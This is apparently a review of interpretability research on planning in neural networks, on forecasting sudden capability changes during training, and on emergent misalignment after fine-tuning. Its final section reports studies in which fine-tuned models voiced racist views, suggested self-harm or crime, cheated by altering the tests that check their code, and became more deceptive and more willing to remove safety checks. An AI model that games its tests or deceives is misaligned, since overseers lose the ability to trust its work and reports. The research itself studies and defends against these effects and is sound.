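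The researchers' prediction was partly correct. Leela's last layer scores a move using only the squares where it starts and ends, so the researchers guessed that the network would store future moves on those squares too. Destination squares mattered, but starting squares and the opponent's reply mattered much less, and the researchers are not sure why. The result is also limited to hard puzzles that Leela solves, and they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. Look-ahead is less surprising in this network than in most, because Leela learned from the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine.

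A network can look ahead and still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that learned priors can override look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended this work on the same version of Leela, so it cannot show whether other chess networks look ahead.

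Similar evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how its actions change the board. The researchers hypothesised which concepts would be useful for planning and looked for them in the agent's activations. They found internal plans for pushing boxes to targets, and they could steer the agent by altering these plans.

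Agents of this type already behaved as if they planned, so the conclusion was not surprising. The paper claims to provide the first evidence beyond behaviour alone that a model-free agent plans.

### How the rhyme experiment worked

Thinking ahead helps players win at chess and solve Sokoban puzzles, but it is less obvious that a network would learn to plan from predicting the next word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it might have planned "rabbit" before starting the line.

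The researchers used circuit tracing, which approximates a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute instead of rebuilding an activation. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The experiment ran as follows:

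1. *Find the candidate word.* The researchers started from the output "rabbit" and traced back which features had promoted it. Some of the important ones represented "rabbit" and "habit" and were active on the newline, the token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line.
2. *Suppress it.* They suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline and let the model write the line again. It now tended to end in "habit".
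3. *Inject another word.* They added a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. The model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", although this does not rhyme with "grab it".
4. *Read the new line.* The words before the ending had changed too. Without "rabbit", for example, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison with an animal.

The researchers then repeated the steering at each position in the text. It changed the final word only when they applied it at the newline, several words before the rhyme. This result best separates planning from improvisation, because a change at the newline should not have affected the rhyme if the model chose it at the last moment.

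In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases. For instance, it continued a poem about moonlight with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the published successes ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

Injecting a word shows that the model can write towards a word represented at the newline, but not that it normally represents one there, so the 70% is not the share of rhymes that the model plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the CLT missed these features in the other poems or the model does not always plan. The researchers also say that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are cases where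 it worked.

### What did the researchers expect?

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". They expected to find two parallel paths near the end of the line, one to make sure the last word made sense and one to make sure it rhymed.

The features at the newline therefore refuted the researchers' prediction, which makes it less likely that they saw planning because they were looking for it. The planning hypothesis then implied that changes at the newline would alter both the last word and the words leading up to it. Those predictions were novel, and they were risky because an improvising model would probably have failed both tests.

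Lindsey and colleagues say they labelled and grouped the features before measuring what the interventions did. Outsiders have to take their word for this, and for what the researchers expected at the start.

### Do open models plan their rhymes?

Anthropic has not released Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights or the CLT, so other groups cannot repeat the experiment. They have tested open models instead, and their results conflict.

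Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model from one rhyme towards another, using differences between average activations at the end of the first line. Google's Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers concluded that even models with 1 billion parameters plan. They seem to have expected to find planning, whereas Anthropic's team expected the opposite. A page on the funding platform Manifund, apparently for this project, gives its goal as showing that language models plan in poetry.

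The steering often worked best at the last word of the first line, which is weak evidence of planning. Even a model that doesn't plan has to use the activation at "wing" to produce a rhyme. If steering makes that activation resemble one for "light", the model will rhyme with "light" without planning. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, which is better evidence of planning.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the last word and the newline separately. They took pairs of first lines with different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one in "fear", and patched activations from the second into the first. A successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" although the prompt says "fright". The table gives the share of lines that switched rhyme when they patched all layers at one position:

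| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Each figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples per pair, but the differences are large. Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the newline. Around layer 30, a few of its attention heads move the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. Patching this route through five heads switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when the newline's whole activation was patched at the best single layer. Patching randomly chosen heads never switched it.

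By contrast, probes could predict the coming rhyme much better from the newline than from the first words of the next line in the largest model of each of the three families. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B seem to have information about the rhyme at the newline that they do not use there. Researchers who used only probes might have concluded that all three models plan at the newline.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), by Hanna and Ameisen, reports a partial success with Qwen3 models. Steering on rhyme features changed the final rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. It also changed the words before the rhyme, but when the researchers kept those words and stopped steering, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They concluded that the models plan forward but not backward. Ameisen also worked on the Claude study, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

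The closest attempt to repeat Anthropic's test of steering at different positions did not find a plan. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) used four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and several public CLTs. Steering raised the probability of the injected word only when applied at the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme. Steering at the newline had no effect on the rhyme.

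Jacopin then steered at the newline and let the models write the whole line. On Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, as in "Around the beach he soon found out", but the steering's effect ended with that word and did not redirect the rhyme.

These tests might have failed because the public CLTs lacked the right features. To check, Jacopin replaced Gemma 2 2B's entire activation at the newline with one from a poem that differed only in the word setting the rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch, and chance could explain the difference. Jacopin, who set the criteria for this test in advance, describes the overall result as a limit on Anthropic's finding, not a refutation.

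In Jacopin's controls, random directions also had their strongest effect at the end of the prompt, because an activation there feeds directly into the next word. An effect at that position is therefore poor evidence of how a model chooses a rhyme. In an earlier study, Jacopin found such an effect and described it as a replication of Anthropic's result. Claude's response at the newline in Anthropic's original experiment is harder to explain this way.

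Jacopin suggests that small models may improvise while larger ones plan. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since Ma and Rui found that Gemma-3-27B uses the newline and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Nobody has established what makes Gemma different.

### A lens for words the model might say later

Circuit tracing requires an expensive CLT. A July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later:

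J = average of ∂h(last layer, position t′) ÷ ∂h(this layer, position t), for all t′ ≥ t

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

The derivative measures how a small change in the activation h would change the last layer's activation, where h is at position t and the last layer's activation is at t or later. The researchers average it over many positions and 1,000 texts. The matrix W then converts the result into a score for each token, as it does at the end of the model. Unlike the logit lens, this method allows for differences in how layers represent information.

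When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it wrote only the numbers, but the lens picked up "halfway" and "done". These words suggest that the model was tracking its progress through the task. They are not evidence of planning on their own, because the lens relies on averages and cannot show what the model does with a representation in a particular text. The lens also detects only single-token words.

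The paper proposes that models reason with these representations, and compares them to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available across the brain. This theory led to a novel prediction. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say later, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted.

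The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, which they had not trained directly. Ordinary generalisation could explain this, since a model that learns to talk about honesty might become more honest for many reasons. Removing the new representations from the model's activations largely reversed the improvement, which is stronger evidence that those representations contributed to it.

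### Could something simpler explain the results?

Pattern completion without planning fits Jacopin's results on small models well. The model would retrieve the sound of the previous line's last word and pick a common word that matches it. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo, 2025) found an attention head in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that promotes phonetic information during rhyming tasks, which is the kind of component this explanation requires. But pattern completion does not explain why Claude, when a feature for "green" was injected, wrote a different line leading to that word, which did not rhyme. If the feature had only put the topic of green into the model's activations, the word should have appeared anywhere in the line, but in most cases it appeared at the end.

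Another possibility is that researchers named the features to fit the story. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* illustrates this risk in GPT-2 Small, using sentences the model must complete, such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The texts that most activated one CLT feature suggested that it helps the model pick a later year. But its measured effect hardly depended on the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. The rhyme experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers tested their labels by intervening and checking what the model wrote.

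Researchers can also find evidence of planning without looking inside a model. Maar and colleagues took the second lines that models had written for couplets, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the missing word. One such fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", which had originally ended in "trick". All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, even though the prompt included no request for a rhyme, so the earlier words in the line must have made it more likely. Shared subject matter may explain part of this, since a first line about moonlight makes both a second line about darkness and the word "night" more likely.

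This test uses only a model's outputs, so anyone with access to Claude could have run a version of it before Anthropic studied the model's internals. Interpretability was needed to discover where Claude stores the planned word and to change the line by intervening there. That more specific finding has generalised least. In Ma and Rui's tests, 13 of the 14 open models showed no clear sign of using the newline.

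## Can internal measurements predict sudden changes during training?

The planning experiments examined models after training. Researchers have also looked inside networks during training, because a network can do badly at a task for most of its training and then quickly master it. Developers would like to predict new abilities, but a model's test scores may not indicate that one is about to appear. If the circuit behind an ability forms gradually, developers might be able to predict the ability by measuring the network's internals.

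The best-understood case is grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. A network soon answers all its training examples correctly but does poorly on new ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on new examples jumps.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

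The researchers then worked out the finished network's algorithm from its weights and activations. Modular addition works like a clock, on which three hours after 11 is 2. The network places each number a on a circle by storing the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/p, where p is 113 and the frequency k sets how many times the numbers go around the circle. The attention and MLP layers combine the values for a and b into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. The network then scores each possible answer c:

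score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score at every frequency. For example, with p = 5, the sum 3 + 4 = 7 leaves a remainder of 2:

| Answer c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
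| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone makes 2 the top answer, but using both increases its lead over the next-best answer from 0.69 to 2.5. Extra frequencies matter more when p is large. With p = 113, a single frequency would give the correct answer a lead of only 0.0015, and the trained network used five frequencies.

A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

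### What changes while test accuracy stays flat

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two progress measures, which track how far a circuit has developed during training. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when the researchers keep only the parts of the logits that belong to the five key frequencies. It falls as the addition algorithm improves. *Excluded loss* is the network's loss on the training examples when the researchers remove only those parts. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network starts to depend on the algorithm.

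The researchers calculated both measures for saved copies of the network from throughout training, and found three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

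The network therefore builds the algorithm well before the jump in test accuracy. The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so the penalty pushes the network towards the algorithm and then makes it discard the memorised answers. Test accuracy improves only during cleanup because, until then, the memorised answers interfere with the algorithm on new examples.

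### Hindsight or forecast?

Nanda and colleagues could calculate restricted loss only because they had already found the five frequencies in the finished network. Someone watching a new run would not know which frequencies to keep. Even if they did, they would not know how far restricted loss has to fall before test accuracy jumps. The researchers acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would happen.

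The measures still tested how grokking happens. The researchers had derived the algorithm from the finished network, and they could have found from the earlier copies that it appeared all at once, at the moment of the jump. That would have refuted the idea of gradual progress, so the result is evidence for that idea, although it is not a forecast of the jump.

Varma and colleagues (2023) went further by predicting new phenomena. Their theory, as Barez and colleagues recount it, explains grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, in which weight decay favours the more efficient one. Memorising becomes less efficient as the number of examples grows, so a network that has grokked should lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on a much smaller dataset. Varma and colleagues called this "ungrokking". They also predicted "semi-grokking", a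 delayed jump to only partial accuracy. Experiments confirmed both predictions, although these concern the conditions under which grokking happens and not when a particular run will jump.

### Do the measures work on other tasks?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the account to other mathematical groups. A group is a collection of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the collection. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group, and so does addition modulo 113. In the proposed algorithm, the network represents each of the two input operations as a matrix, multiplies the matrices and gives the highest score to the answer that matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the scores reduce to the cosine formula.

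Chughtai and colleagues found evidence for this algorithm in networks trained on seven groups. On the reordering task, restricted and excluded loss again revealed memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. However, a group usually has several sets of matrices a network could use, and 50 networks that differed only in their random starting points varied in which sets they learned and how many. Many learned more complex sets, although the researchers had expected networks to tend to learn simpler ones. This makes forecasting difficult, because a measure based on the sets one network learned may not apply to the next.

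In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up for reorderings of five and six objects and reached a different explanation. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in one trivial case. In their account, neurons track which class a reordering belongs to, such as all those that move the first object to the fifth position, and the network identifies the answer by combining enough of these facts.

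The new account led to some unusual predictions. In this account, each neuron adds a number for the first reordering to a number for the second, and the result depends on whether the two cancel. Reversing the signs of both numbers should therefore do no harm, while reversing only one should ruin the answer. In 128 networks, reversing both left accuracy at 100% and reversing one reduced it to 0%. The account also implies that the networks lose useful information when ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which turns negative totals positive, should help. The replacement did reduce the loss, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

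Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their own explanation equally well, because the two algorithms produce similar patterns in the logits. Restricted loss could therefore have tracked the circuit's formation correctly even if Chughtai and colleagues were wrong about what the circuit computes. A smooth progress measure could still be useful as a warning in that case, but it is weak evidence for the explanation behind it.

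Networks can also solve the original addition task in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm, which they call the Pizza. Like the algorithm from the earlier work, which they call the Clock, it places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 and the midpoint between 12 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and the network can recognise the sum from the line on which the midpoint falls.

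The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 5 and 11 also add up to 4 modulo 12, but their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every such line. The Pizza's scores therefore contain an extra factor that shrinks to zero for opposite numbers:

score(c) = sum over k of |cos(πk(a − b) ÷ p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ p)

To test this, the researchers reduced trained networks to a single circle. In a transformer whose attention weights they held constant, accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza predicts. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock. In a standard transformer, accuracy did not depend on the difference. Networks tended to switch from the Pizza to the Clock as the researchers gave attention a larger role.

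Many networks used neither. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by the researchers' criterion. A progress measure designed around circles would not apply to the others.

### Forecasts that do not need the algorithm

A measure that doesn't depend on the final algorithm could be used on a new run. According to Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), Notsawo and colleagues (2023) used only oscillations in the loss curve early in training to predict whether a network would grok. Their method doesn't predict when the jump will come.

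Other measures use a network's weights or activations without identifying a circuit. The overall size of the weights often falls when a network groks, but *ILDR* (2026) notes that this usually happens during or after the jump. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses spectral entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate a network's representations. The paper fits a curve to 1,428 measurements from ten runs, relating this entropy to the time left before grokking. The curve explains about 54% of the variation and gives an average warning of about 12,000 steps.

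That warning time is less useful than it sounds, because the paper counts it from the first step at which the prediction is within 20% of the true time, and nobody watching a run could recognize that step when it came. The curve also comes from runs that grokked, so its fit does not show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

The local learning coefficient is a more theoretical measure. It describes how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a particular solution. Suppose we look at all nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as follows:

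volume ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a network with one weight w and a loss of w², reducing ε by a factor of 100 makes the range of acceptable weights ten times narrower, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the range becomes only about three times narrower, so λ is 1/4. A lower λ means more weight settings work almost equally well, and in this sense the solution is simpler. If λ changes during training, the network has probably moved to a different kind of solution, even if its loss has hardly changed.

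Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used the coefficient to divide the training of transformers into stages. Howe notes that they identified these stages retrospectively. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) later proposed spectral early-warning signals for several kinds of transition but, according to Howe, did not report warning times or false-alarm rates.

Howe's own results show why those figures matter. Howe tested several signals on 466 grokking runs, including some with training changes that shifted when the jump occurred. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the size of the weights gave early warning under ordinary training, but the median warning fell to zero when Howe controlled that size directly. A spectral measure initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training rather than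 the approaching jump.

### The formation of induction heads

In language models, the best-known sudden change is the formation of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that these heads appear abruptly and early in training, in models of any size with at least two layers. They argued that the heads are mainly responsible for in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a later study that attributes learning from examples in the prompt to a different type of head.

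Aoyama and colleagues found that two training settings predict when induction heads form:

number of updates = 574,000 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the batch size, the number of text sequences in each update to the weights, and C is the length of those sequences in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch size reduces this by 23%. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers estimated the formula's three constants from observed transitions, so the correlation is better evidence that the formula fits the data than that it can forecast transitions.

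A developer could use the formula before training starts and without looking inside the model, which makes it a strong black-box baseline. But researchers had to study the internals of earlier models to discover induction heads. The formula also gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether a particular run is ahead or behind.

### A forecast for each run

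Howe tried to predict those differences from the circuit. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the previous-token head should form first and could give early warning of the induction head. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random seeds. The models took between 5,650 and 7,400 steps to learn to continue repeated sequences.

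The previous-token head passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared. The runs passed it in almost the same order as they later acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss alone ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change already under way. Howe had chosen the loss threshold with hindsight to make this baseline as strong as possible.

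Howe then tested the rule on new runs without changing it. The rule predicted that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was correct in all ten runs of a wider model with less repetition in its training data, and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language. Howe also trained networks that could not learn the ability, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them triggered a false alarm.

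The rule failed in a language that Howe designed to break it, where knowing the previous token was useful for other reasons. Previous-token heads formed in all ten networks that could not learn to continue sequences, so the rule gave a false alarm for each network. Howe had also fixed a stricter rule in advance, which required both the head and early signs that the network was continuing sequences. This rule gave no false alarms, and in the networks that did learn, it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

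Changing the speed of training also broke the fixed waiting time. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at about 84% of the time needed to acquire the ability, which suggested a new rule:

time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

Howe had found this pattern after the fact, so it needed a new test. Howe fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, so an alarm at step 5,000 would predict that the ability appears between steps 5,550 and 6,800. All five runs at a new learning rate fell within the range. The prediction was fairly safe, because the range covered nearly all of the earlier 80 runs, but the observed values of 1.16 to 1.23 were close to the expected 1.19. Nobody knows why the alarm comes at this point.

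These are the clearest forward tests of an internal measurement during language-model training, but they come from one author and cover one ability in very small models. Howe recorded the plans in a public code repository before collecting the data, but did not file them with an outside registry. Checkpoints from seven series of public models in the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families support part of the result, because previous-token heads formed before the ability in all seven. Those checkpoints are too far apart to test precise forecasts, and there is only one run for each set of training conditions.

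Howe lists several obstacles to using the method on frontier models. Induction heads have a known precursor, but most abilities that worry developers do not, and finding one would itself require mechanistic interpretability. Developers also usually train a frontier model only once, so they would have no similar runs for estimating the waiting time. They would also lack runs in which the ability cannot form, which they would need to measure false alarms.

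## Can internal features predict how fine-tuning will generalize?

Howe could look for early signs of induction heads because researchers already knew which ability would develop. Prediction is harder for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Developers choose the examples, but they don't always know what else the model will learn from them.

### Emergent misalignment

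In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a hidden security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. It expressed racist and sexist views and suggested self-harm, according to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" to describe how narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

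Betley and colleagues surveyed researchers before publication, and the respondents found the results highly unexpected. The internal explanations came later, so the original effect does not count as a successful prediction for any of them, and they still have to be tested on new predictions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o gave suggestions such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

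*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and more strongly in larger ones. Models usually mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. However, Kaczér and colleagues cite work that consistently produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A good theory should therefore predict when the effect occurs as well as explain it.

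### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE):

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment.
2. They ranked the SAE's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 candidates.
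3. They steered the original model with each candidate and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment without making the model incoherent. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.
4. They read the texts that most strongly activated these ten features.

The most influential feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give it. Since these characters also behave badly in other ways, the model does too.

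Some of the evidence for this account comes from outputs alone. The researchers rewarded insecure code in a version of o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, and it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". Someone reading that text could have guessed the explanation without an SAE.

The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. But the researchers had ranked the features by their average rise in nine of the misaligned models, so their selection method partly explains this result. Two other results are better evidence.

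The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although those models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. A developer could therefore use the feature as a warning that more data of the same kind would be harmful. But the developer would have to fine-tune a model first, and a warning at 5% could be a false alarm, since those models had not misbehaved in the test.

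They also trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tasks, for example by altering the tests that check its code. This model also scored 0% for misalignment, but the feature was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests showed that the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. The researchers had chosen the feature using different models, so this result comes closer to a novel prediction. Still, behavioural tests were enough to find the problem once the researchers knew what to test for.

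### A shared misalignment direction

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona that the model already has, different harmful datasets should change the model's activations in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team took a fine-tuned model's average activation on misaligned answers and subtracted its average on aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

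The transfer between models is the most informative result, because a direction that worked only in its original model might reflect that model's particular training data. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for specific kinds of misalignment, so the shared direction doesn't fully explain the misalignment.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for the components behind such directions. It ranked attention heads in several fine-tuned models and found that three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every model. Activations from these heads in one model could partly replace those in another. This suggests that fine-tuning reuses existing components, but since the replacement was only partial, the rest of the mechanism could differ between models.

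### How persona vectors screen training data

An explanation of misaligned models is less useful to a developer than a warning before training. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to get one in *Persona Vectors*. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The procedure has two stages, the first of which finds the direction:

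1. Ask the model the same questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be helpful.
2. Use another language model to discard answers that do not show the requested trait.
3. Average the activations over the remaining answers of each kind, and subtract:

v = average activation for evil answers − average activation for helpful answers

The second stage compares the training data with what the model would have written anyway:

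projection difference = average of v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is a prompt from the training data, y is the response the data provides, and y′ is the model's own response to the same prompt. The model computes the activation a(x, y) while processing y.

Suppose activations consist of two numbers, and the average is (4, 5) for evil answers and (1, 1) for helpful ones. The difference is (3, 4), which becomes v = (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. Two imaginary datasets then score as follows:

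| Dataset | Training response | Projection on v | Model's own response | Projection on v | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | (3, 2) | 3.4 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Lines for a film villain | (3, 2) | 3.4 | (1, 3.5) | 3.4 | 0 |

The training responses are equally "evil" in both datasets. But the model already writes villains' lines this way when asked, so training on them should not make it more evil. Training on the medical data should, because the model does not normally answer medical questions this way.

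Runjin Chen's team reported that fine-tuning on datasets with larger projection differences produced models that showed more of the trait. They also reported that the amount of the trait correlated with the shift in a model's activations during fine-tuning. Only the projection difference can forecast the result, because the shift can't be measured until training ends.

### Does removing the flagged data help?

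In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested such scores by using them to filter training data. In each of four datasets, half the examples were harmless and half contained insecure code, bad medical advice, objectionable opinions or mathematical mistakes. They scored every example, removed those with the highest scores and retrained the model. In every setting, this made the model substantially less evil. If the scores had been wrong, it should have stayed about as evil as before.

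Kowal and colleagues' own method worked best. It estimates how slightly increasing the weight of one training example would change the model's activation along v. But it took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projection difference, which performed about as well as an older influence method in many settings.

Their mathematics also explains what the cheaper method leaves out. A full estimate has the form:

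influence = v · M · g

The vector g describes how the training example pushes the model's activations, and the matrix M describes how learning from that example would affect activations on a different prompt. Kowal and colleagues get the projection difference from this formula by replacing M with the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, and approximating g by the difference between the training response and the model's own response.

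But generalization depends on M. Leaving it out of the formula means assuming that a push towards evil on a coding question will carry over to a question about daily life. The retraining experiments suggest that this assumption often holds for these traits, though they don't show that it would hold for a trait that stays within one subject.

### Changing what the model learns

Interventions during training can test whether a direction is part of the reason for the generalization. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) did this with concept ablation fine-tuning. They identified directions for unwanted concepts and removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning:

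new a = a − (a · v)v

If v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 2) has a projection of 3.4 onto v, so the method subtracts (2.04, 2.72) and leaves (0.96, −0.72), which has no component along v. The model must then fit the training data without using this direction. Casademunt and colleagues found that this changed how the model generalized from the same data. If the direction were only a by-product of misalignment, removing it should have made little difference.

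Runjin Chen's team proposed preventive steering, which adds the evil vector during training. The vector supplies the activation that the model would otherwise learn to produce from the bad examples, so training should change the weights less in that direction. Developers stop adding the vector after training.

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventive steering with several alternatives. The steering prevented emergent misalignment very well in ordinary fine-tuning and kept the model coherent. But it could stop a model from learning a harmless task through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards instead of example answers. It also made the model worse at learning narrow behaviour that a developer might want to teach.

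One simpler alternative was to replace the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives, with "You are an evil, malicious assistant" during training. This worked well in a model with 32 billion parameters but less well in one with 7 billion. The best method overall mixed in ordinary, safe examples, chosen because misaligned models found them much harder to predict than an aligned model did:

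score = (misaligned models' loss − aligned model's loss) ÷ (aligned model's loss + ε)

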